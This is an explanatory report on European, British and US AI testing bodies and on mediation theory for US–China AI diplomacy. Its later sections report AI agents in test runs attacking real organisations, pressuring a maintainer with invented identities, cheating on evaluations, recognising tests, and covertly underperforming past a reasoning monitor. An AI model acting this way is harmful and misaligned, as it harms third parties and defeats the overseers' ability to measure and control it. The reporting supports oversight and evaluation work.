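# Technical expertise as a source of European standing in frontier AI risk diplomacy

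## Which bodies in Europe, Britain and the United States deal with frontier AI risk?

Frontier AI risk is the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable artificial intelligence models. A model might, for instance, help an amateur make a chemical weapon or act on its own in ways its makers cannot control. The European Union, Britain and the United States each have a public body that works on these risks, all set up in 2023 or early 2024. The bodies differ in whom they answer to, what the law lets them do and how they get information about the models.

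Most frontier models come from outside Europe. The leading ones are American, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese, from companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. The US and Chinese governments have also begun to discuss the risks with each other. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the two presidents agreed on an intergovernmental AI dialogue in San Francisco in November 2023, and their teams held a first round in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting "a mismatch" because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

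The next firm step came two years later, in May 2026, when Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported the confirmation and mentioned terrorists and criminal gangs among the shared worries. By July the talks were planned for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American delegation. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, noted that these would be the first official AI talks between the two countries under President Trump.

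On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not imply that the talks cover only future systems. In its statement a day later, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

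The arrangement is bilateral, so any third party that wants a part in it, as a mediator or trusted adviser, has to give both governments a reason to let it in. The American side has shown little interest in wider arrangements. Mondaq's legal article *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, argued at the UN Security Council two days before the announcement that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. One thing Europe might offer the two governments is knowledge of the models themselves.

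### The terms

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate duties for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained core of a product, such as the language model that writes a chatbot's answers, and a system is the product that a company builds around it, such as the chatbot itself. *Article 3* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can integrate into many different systems. The definition does not cover models still in research, development or prototyping until they reach the market.

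A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not users pay, so a company that gives away an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can also be a provider. The lawmakers exempted companies that use their own model for purely internal processes, provided that the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. In the explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they dealt separately with models that carry systemic risk because of their "potential significantly negative effects".

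The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could do. To meet the legal definition, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale. It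 adds that a model below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through its reach or through scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and extra steps.

"Frontier model" is the everyday term for a model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The Act does not define it, though its term "high-impact capabilities" comes close. Both terms are relative, so a model can drop out of the frontier without changing, because others have passed it. A regulator or tester who knew the frontier well in 2024 may know little about the frontier of 2026.

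An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, which the American company Scale AI released in October 2026. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Many of the questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure could yield a useful material or a harmful one. The testers wanted to know how much "uplift" a model gives, or how far it takes users beyond what they already know. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, while the best were right about 67% of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The researchers were more surprised that models that recognised a question as potentially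 dual-use still answered it in most cases.

A score like this measures uplift only indirectly. It shows how good the model's answers are, but a novice in a laboratory might fail to use a correct answer or might find the same answer in a textbook. Scale also kept the questions private, because a model that has seen a test in training can do well on it without the underlying ability.

### The AI Office

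The European Commission founded the European AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February, before the AI Act became law. The decision places the Office within the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department for digital policy, and makes it subject to that department's annual management plan. In the AI Act, any reference to the AI Office is legally a reference to the Commission.

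The Office's mandate covers both regulation and testing. The decision tasked it with developing tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible breaches of the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had the power to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models and impose fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the Office is the only body in the EU competent to supervise providers of general-purpose models.

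The AI Office also represents the Commission in international forums, including the G7, the G20, the OECD and the network of national AI safety institutes, where part of its task is to promote the EU's own approach to trustworthy AI. The Commission wanted the new structure to have "a global vocation", but the founding decision left the EU's foreign and security policy with the European External Action Service, the Union's diplomatic corps. The officials who are supposed to understand the models therefore work in a different institution from those who handle relations with Washington and Beijing. This is normal in any large government, but it means that the Office's expertise is not automatically available in negotiations.

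ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has an interest in frontier models because they can find and exploit software flaws. INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, is a partnership of four existing public bodies.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began as the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. The government launched it as an institute at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in 2023 because, the institute says, responsible action on AI "requires technical expertise about AI to be available in the heart of government". It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

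*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, presented it as the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety for the public interest. The institute was to examine and test new types of AI, "so that we understand what each new model is capable of", do fundamental research, and make its work available to the world. It has had a foreign audience in mind from the start, and its mission today is to equip "governments", in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks.

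The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does testing and research but does not regulate. It answers to ministers, though official sources differ on which ones. The government's website lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, while its own website lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The most likely explanation is that it moved recently and one of the sites has not been updated.

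### CAISI

The American body has changed its name twice. According to the EA Crux Project's online reference work *US AISI*, it started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that earlier policy had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), almost certainly because Trump's executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most of the literature uses the name CAISI.

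The mandate kept almost the same wording through the second change, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) and the centre's current home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, show. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, a narrower list than the EU's, which also covers discrimination and fundamental rights. It also assesses adversaries' AI, including possible backdoors, and has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

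CAISI is also to represent American interests abroad and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The AI Office enforces the kind of regulation that Washington tends to describe in those words, so the two bodies meet partly as fellow specialists and partly as opponents. Both take part, along with the British institute, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where Christoph notes that members are working on shared approaches to evaluation.

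CAISI does not regulate, and American companies submit to its tests voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June 2026 requires agencies to design a framework in which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 10 November that would make pre-release reviews compulsory but give the models to the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CAISI also lacks a firm basis in statute. A House committee advanced a bill to put it into law only in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

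Who oversees the US centre is now in question. Formally, it answers to the Commerce Department through NIST. On 12 October 2026 The Information reported that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two anonymous former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story also said that the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress its findings, while others think that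 closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money.

### Reading, testing and building

A public body can learn about a model by reading what the company discloses, testing the model, or building one of its own.

Regulators learn about AI models by reading company documents, and the AI Office has the strongest legal claim to them. These documents can cover matters that are hard to see from outside, such as what data went into training and what the company's own safety tests found. However, the regulator depends on the company for this information. A law can punish a provider for a false or incomplete answer, but it cannot obtain a measurement that nobody at the company made.

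UK AISI and CAISI rely mainly on testing. The tester chooses the questions and sees the answers directly, so the results do not depend on the company's own claims. However, an evaluation can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for, and a company that takes part voluntarily can withdraw access. Models can also cheat, and CAISI's research blog has a post on this problem in evaluations of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

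Building a frontier model teaches things that the other two ways teach only in part, above all how choices in training lead to behaviour in use. None of the three bodies builds such models. The companies that do, in Europe chiefly Mistral AI in Paris, have this knowledge, and a government that wanted it would need either a close relationship with such a company or its own laboratory.

The three kinds of knowledge can be combined, and the AI Act allows the Commission to move from documents to tests when the documents leave it unsure. But knowledge that is useful to a supervisor may carry little weight with other governments, and it is unclear which of the three would help Europe be heard on these risks abroad, particularly in Washington and Beijing.

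## How can technical knowledge help a third party mediate between rivals?

A mediator is an outsider who helps the two sides of a dispute reach an agreement that either could refuse. Much of the work, such as finding a venue or keeping tempers down, needs no technical knowledge, but four of a mediator's jobs may need it. To illustrate them, suppose that the United States and China each promise not to release an AI model that gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.

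Before signing, both governments have to accept that some models can give this help, or soon will. Neither is likely to take the other's word for it, so a third party could supply facts that both accept, which is also the purpose of international scientific reports on AI risk. Then somebody has to draft terms that define "serious help" as a score on a particular test and specify who runs the test and whether updated models must be retested. Once the agreement is in force, somebody has to verify compliance by testing models and reporting violations.

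The mediator's remaining job is to handle sensitive information. Neither government would want to show the other exactly which dangerous questions its models can answer, but each might show a third party, which would tell the other government only whether the model is within the limit. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* deals with a related problem, in which negotiators hold back concessions that the other side could later use against them. It explores how a mediator could guarantee that both sides deliver what they promised.

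Sharing a general fact about the technology threatens neither rival in particular, while reporting that one side has cheated hurts that side. Political scientists have mostly studied these two situations separately.

### Experts and uncertain governments

In *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas explained that a government facing a new technical problem often does not know its own interests because it cannot tell what a given policy would lead to. It therefore turns to specialists, who explain causes and effects, point out links with other issues and suggest policies. If specialists in several countries hold the same views, their governments may come to want compatible things.

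Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. He expected them to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, which a lobby would not do. That willingness to withdraw is a large part of why a government might trust them.

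His account fits the jobs of supplying facts and drafting terms. In the same issue, contributors described how such networks influenced ozone protection and whaling management. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that American experts played a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control, although they were several factions with some common ground. Because these experts came from one of the two rivals, the case shows that expert ideas can help rivals cooperate, but not that the experts have to come from a third party.

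Haas acknowledged that politics tends to decide the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, and that the distribution of power between states limits what any network can achieve. Leaders may also consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have somebody to blame if it fails. On AI, specialists disagree openly about how likely the gravest risks are, so a European expert who speaks about loss of control has less authority than a chemist who reports what a model got right. The evidence for the theory is also fairly thin. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the idea had developed little and that most researchers had looked only at scientists, often in single case studies.

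### Believing a mediator about the other side's resolve

Haas set aside uncertainty about other governments' intentions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd took it up in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), which begins with two mediators who gave much the same warning. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where the Russians warned Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

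Kydd's explanation is that Haig sympathised with Britain, while Russia leaned towards Serbia. In his model of why this matters, one side holds something the other might fight for, but does not know how costly its opponent would find a war. The mediator has some possibly mistaken information about that cost and sends a message. The first side then decides how much to offer.

A mediator who tells one side that its opponent will fight leads that side to offer more, which lowers the risk of war, while saying that the opponent is weak shrinks the offer and raises the risk. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore always say that the opponent will fight, whatever the truth, and the listener will learn to ignore the message. Kydd proved that a mediator will be truthful only if its bias towards the listener is above a certain minimum, so that it cares enough about the listener's share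 to admit when the opponent is bluffing. If the bias is too strong, however, the mediator will urge the listener to concede less than is in the listener's own interest.

The proof covers only one tactic, in which a mediator asks for a concession by warning that the other side is resolute. Kydd also assumed that the mediator already has useful information and would rather see some deal than none. He acknowledged that the Serbian case is contested, since another scholar has argued that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and that the invasion threat was unimportant.

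This result is awkward for Europe. If European diplomats warned Beijing that Washington would walk away without a particular concession, Beijing would have reason to discount the warning, because most EU states are American allies. Washington might believe a similar warning about Beijing, but only if the Europeans knew something about China that the Americans did not. Kydd noted that mediators are rarely both close to one side and well informed about the other, because people who know a government well often come to share its views.

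Other scholars disagree about bias. Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, combined a model with data on past conflicts and found that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Rauchhaus's neutral mediator prefers an outcome somewhere between the settlements on offer, whereas Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care about the terms at all. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that democracy is another source of honesty, because democratic governments are more likely to be caught by a free press and so have more to lose by deceiving the parties. This would help Britain as much as Europe.

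### Believing a mediator about compliance

Rivals who agree on terms may still suspect each other of planning to cheat. Kydd (2005) studied which mediators can reassure them in *The Honest Broker*, a working paper he published in revised form the next year. In his model, each side gets 1 if both honour the deal and 0 if both break it. If only one side breaks it, that side gets *b* and the other loses *a*.

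Suppose a working deal is worth 1 to a side, being cheated is worth −*a*, cheating is worth *b*, and a deal that both sides break is worth 0. Let θ be the probability that the other side honours the deal. Honouring it then yields θ − (1 − θ)*a* on average, and breaking it yields θ*b*. A side with *b* below 1 would rather keep a working deal than exploit it, but it will honour the deal only if θ is at least *a*/(1 + *a* − *b*). If the loss from being cheated equals the gain from a working deal (*a* = 1) and cheating brings half that gain (*b* = 0.5), the threshold is two thirds.

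The mediator knows something about each side's past behaviour and can tell each of them privately whether the other is trustworthy. A mediator who only wants cooperation will vouch for everybody, so neither side learns anything. A mediator who favours one side will vouch for it even if it is untrustworthy. Kydd proved that, in a single round, only a mediator who would rather see the deal fail than see either side cheated can be honest with both. In a repeated game, a mediator who loses all future work after vouching for a cheat can be somewhat biased and still tell the truth. Kydd concluded that unbiased mediators are best at building trust, though he recommended biased ones for conveying information about resolve.

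In an illustrative case, a government thinks it 50% likely that its rival is honouring a limit, and a third party tests the rival's AI models. A compliant rival gets a clean report 90% of the time, so in 100 such cases, 45 of the 50 compliant rivals get one. If the tester is honest and catches 80% of violations, 10 of the 50 cheating rivals also get a clean report. A clean report therefore raises the government's belief that its rival is complying from 50% to 45/55, or about 82%.

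| Tester | Cheats with a clean report, out of 50 | Belief after a clean report | Above the two-thirds threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, catches 80% of violations | 10 | 82% | Yes |
| Honest, catches 40% of violations | 30 | 60% | No |
| Catches 80%, hides half of those | 30 | 60% | No |

A skilled tester who conceals half of the violations is only as useful as an honest one who misses most of them. With the payoffs above, neither would persuade a government to keep its side of the bargain. If the government wrongly suspects an honest and skilled tester of hiding half the violations, its belief still rises only to 60%, so technical skill is of little use without a reputation for candour.

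A tester's incompetence is easier to remedy than its dishonesty. If the weaker tester's errors are independent, four clean reports in a row would raise the belief that the rival is complying to about 84%, though false alarms mean that a compliant rival would get such a run only about two thirds of the time. Repeating the test does not help if the method has a blind spot or if the tester conceals violations for a political reason, since the same problem will recur each time. European officials who had staked their prestige on an agreement would have a reason to conceal violations, and so would a tester whose income depended on one of the parties.

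### Information of one's own

Kydd assumed that the mediator has information of its own. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, asked what happens when a mediator has only the information the two sides give it. In their example, one country proposes how to divide something worth 1, and the other either accepts or fights. Fighting costs the second country either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only that country knows which. The proposer does best on average by making a demand that a high-cost opponent would accept and a low-cost opponent would reject, so war breaks out half the time.

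Honest disclosure would prevent the war, but an opponent that would suffer heavily from fighting gains 0.4 by pretending that it would suffer little. It will tell a mediator the same lie if it expects the proposer to believe the mediator. If it expects the proposer to ignore the mediator, it has no reason to lie, but telling the truth won't change the outcome either. Fey and Ramsay proved that no set of rules and no kind of mediator solves this problem. A mediator can change the outcome only if it has an independent source of information.

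They tested the claim on 688 disputes that began between 1937 and 1984. Mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other forms of mediation helped. They cite the American official Robert Gates as an example of a mediator with something to add. In 1990 he showed Indian and Pakistani leaders US intelligence and war-gaming results on the likely consequences of a war.

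This result is the best theoretical argument for European testing capacity. Fey and Ramsay distinguish facts that an outsider can measure, such as how much oil lies under a disputed territory, from a government's resolve, which only that government can reveal. An AI model's capabilities are much more like the oil. A tester with access to the model can find out, without asking its owner, how many dangerous chemistry questions it answers. But no evaluation will show whether Beijing or Washington would really stop a training run, because that is a matter of resolve.

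### The case for leverage

None of this proves that governments choose mediators for their knowledge. The mediation scholars Saadia Touval and William Zartman, whom Kydd quotes, wrote that "leverage is the ticket to mediation". They argued that mediators succeed by offering rewards or threatening penalties, and that having interests of their own need not disqualify them. Others consider neutrality more important, at least for mediators too weak to apply pressure. Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, found that impartiality and interest affect the chance of success in combination, rather than separately.

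Some of the evidence for information supports this rival view. Fey and Ramsay report a study by Burcu Savun in which the predicted chance of success was 1.4% for mediators with no independent information and 39.7% for those with a lot. But Savun measured information by embassies, trade and military alliances, which may bring influence as well as knowledge. Gates may also have had influence because he represented a superpower. Fey and Ramsay also describe a laboratory experiment in which 212 students negotiated a border crisis. Mediation made agreement more likely whether or not the mediator could reward and punish the parties, but only mediators who could do so shortened the crisis and improved the results.

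A government with influence in both capitals but no laboratory could also hire experts, paying a testing company to design the evaluations and lawyers to write the text. This would work well for drafting but less well for verification, because the government would still have to persuade both rivals that the testing company will report what it finds.

Washington and Beijing also have their own experts and can test each other's open-weight models without help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. An outside tester is most useful when a rival cannot obtain the model because the company keeps the parameters private or has not yet released it. To test such a model thoroughly, the third party needs access from whoever holds it, which technical skill alone does not secure.

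## What do the British and American institutes learn by testing models themselves?

AISI and CAISI already have access to unreleased models, which an outside tester would need to check compliance with an agreement. AI companies grant this access voluntarily, and one reason to do so is that government testers know things that private ones do not. AISI argued in 2024 that state testers can use national security information in their work, which would help them judge, for instance, whether an answer about a pathogen is really dangerous.

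### How the AI Security Institute tests a model

Testing starts with an agreement between an institute and a company. The AI Security Institute calls its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. It expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards. By February 2024, the institute had begun testing models before their release, and in its first year it concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best existing systems.

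The company then gives the testers a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its development. Later checkpoints can be noticeably stronger, so an early test may understate how capable the released model is.

AI companies normally protect a model with classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. They treat AISI as a trusted partner and let it switch these filters off, so it can measure what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. Testing with the filters on measures how hard they are to bypass. In February 2026 AISI researchers published an automated method for defeating even the best-defended systems.

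The AI Security Institute (AISI) has test suites covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous action, safeguards and effects on society, and said in 2024 that building them had taken thousands of hours. The cyber suite has 95 short tasks in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task, the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack in many connected steps.

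Testers must also decide how long a model may work, which they measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI limits the short tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. It allows up to 100 million on the ranges, where models' results kept improving up to the limit.

Finally, the institute publishes some results on its own site, and the company may include others in the model's system card, which describes the model and its safety tests. In April 2024 AISI also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so a foreign government can examine the tools itself.

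All of this costs money: about $80 million a year, if the Associated Press's comparison with CAISI is right.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The model starts by exploring the network and must finish in full control of it, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the range. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

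Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this checkpoint completed the attack in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

With only ten attempts, a gap at least as wide as three against six would turn up by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons even if the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good. Another range, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before the newer Mythos did so in three of ten attempts.

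AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not tell how the model would fare against a well-defended one. AISI's test ranges have no human defenders and little defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers had also given the model access to the network at the start.

AISI's suite of shorter tasks can no longer measure how much better the next model is. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time,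 even with the low token limit.

An international agreement that used such a test would have the same problem. A limit set at completing "The Last Ones" would have excluded no models in March 2026 and two by May, so negotiators would need someone to keep building harder tests.

### The runs that reached the real internet

In late July 2026 AISI compared an older cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Its testers switched off the companies' classifiers and left internet access open, so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

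AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
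|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions in the table came from one long effort by a single agent, so they should not be read as a rate of one in five for Mythos 5. That agent also affected other runs, because later agents found and reused accounts and instructions it had left on GitHub, the website where programmers share code. An error in the task prompt also led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the task by permitted means, although others misbehaved with correct instructions.

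The instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI said that it could not yet tell how far the agents had treated the exercise as fictional.

In its own tests, AISI saw deception and autonomous action emerge in the real world without specific prompting, more clearly than it ever had before. It could hardly have learned this from a company's documents. But it found out by accident, because nobody was watching the runs live and general security monitoring caught the problem. AISI admitted that it had not revisited its decision to allow internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it has since promised live monitoring and tighter network controls.

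Private testers have made similar mistakes. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a security firm that tests its models, had mistakenly given some of them internet access. Those models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI disclosed its own incident about a week after discovering it, said it would work with the American evaluation group METR on an independent review, and published a further analysis in October. This probably helped its reputation for candour more than its reputation for competence. A body that hopes to certify other people's AI models needs both, but Kydd's work suggests that rivals have little use for a skilled tester who hides bad news.

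### GPT-6 Astra

AISI based a test on the July incident. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the institute put the model in simulations of a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models wrote the replies that the software tools and websites would have given.

Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Some of these attacks involved fake identities and malicious contributions to other people's software. When the testers ruled out the internet more explicitly in the instructions, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

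Clearer instructions removed nearly all of the behaviour, which suggests that much of it depends on ambiguous instructions. The remaining 0.4% might still matter to an operator running thousands of agents. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes carried on after receiving only automated replies.

On 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) gave the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra figure is higher than the 12% in the system card, probably because the two come from different versions of the test, so it is safer to compare the two models' rates in AISI's results than to compare AISI's figure with the system card's.

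The comparison is awkward for OpenAI, which had described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. It had also run hard hacking tasks with a tempting but forbidden system within reach, and found that Astra seldom attacked it.

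Both results can be true, since most coding work is nothing like a near-impossible hacking exercise. But a reader relying on OpenAI's figures would have ranked the two models in the opposite order from AISI for the situation it tested. This is the best evidence in these cases that a government gains something by choosing what to test.

### CAISI's agreements and its silence

The American centre works in much the same way. In April 2024 it and AISI agreed to test models together, share access and exchange staff. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In November and December the two institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

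The partnership has continued after a change of administration and a change of name. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found was behind the leading American models in cyber capability.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover joint research and testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, the same arrangement that lets AISI measure underlying capability.

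CAISI told MeriTalk that it had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (*CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). So although the companies remained willing, the government changed the purpose of the testing after an election. A foreign government that relied on CAISI's findings would have to plan for this happening again.

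CAISI's leadership is also unsettled. Chris Fall had just become director when the centre announced the May agreements, but it had no permanent director by the time of the Associated Press's November story. The same story described a halt in publishing, which, together with the White House's growing role, makes the centre a weaker source for anyone outside the American government. CAISI may know a great deal about unreleased American models, but other countries cannot judge its methods if it does not publish them, and Beijing would have little reason to believe a summary alone.

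### The limits of voluntary testing

A company that grants access voluntarily also decides how much to grant. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that looks for deception in AI models, had three days with Astra, with fast access to its written reasoning on only two. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning at all, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

AISI also had trouble testing Astra. It tested whether the model had abilities that would help it escape monitoring, but could not complete the tests for these abilities in longer tasks. OpenAI's interface also failed to supply up to 80% of the reasoning summaries in long simulated cyber runs. Following one of the lessons of July, AISI had planned to use such summaries to monitor models during its own tests.

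Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was weak evidence either way because the model recognised the test so often and there was little time for testing.

This problem can bias a result in either direction. A model might behave well because it has recognised a test, or attack a target because it takes the target to be fake. AISI acknowledged that its Astra results would be much weaker evidence if the model attacked only when it had correctly recognised that the setting was simulated. But it also noted that models from other companies had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

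Some models get good scores by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so testers have to read the transcripts of what it did as well as checking the scores.

For arms control, the more worrying possibility is a model that deliberately scores too low. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. With Sol, the monitor had caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

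Astra was told to underperform in this experiment, so the result does not show that it would do so without being told to. But a government that had promised to keep its companies' models below some limit would have a motive to give the same instruction. Talking to the finished model would then not be enough for a verifier, who would also want to see how the company trained it and test several checkpoints, or else work with the trained parameters directly.

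Evaluators who work inside a company might get closer to that. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

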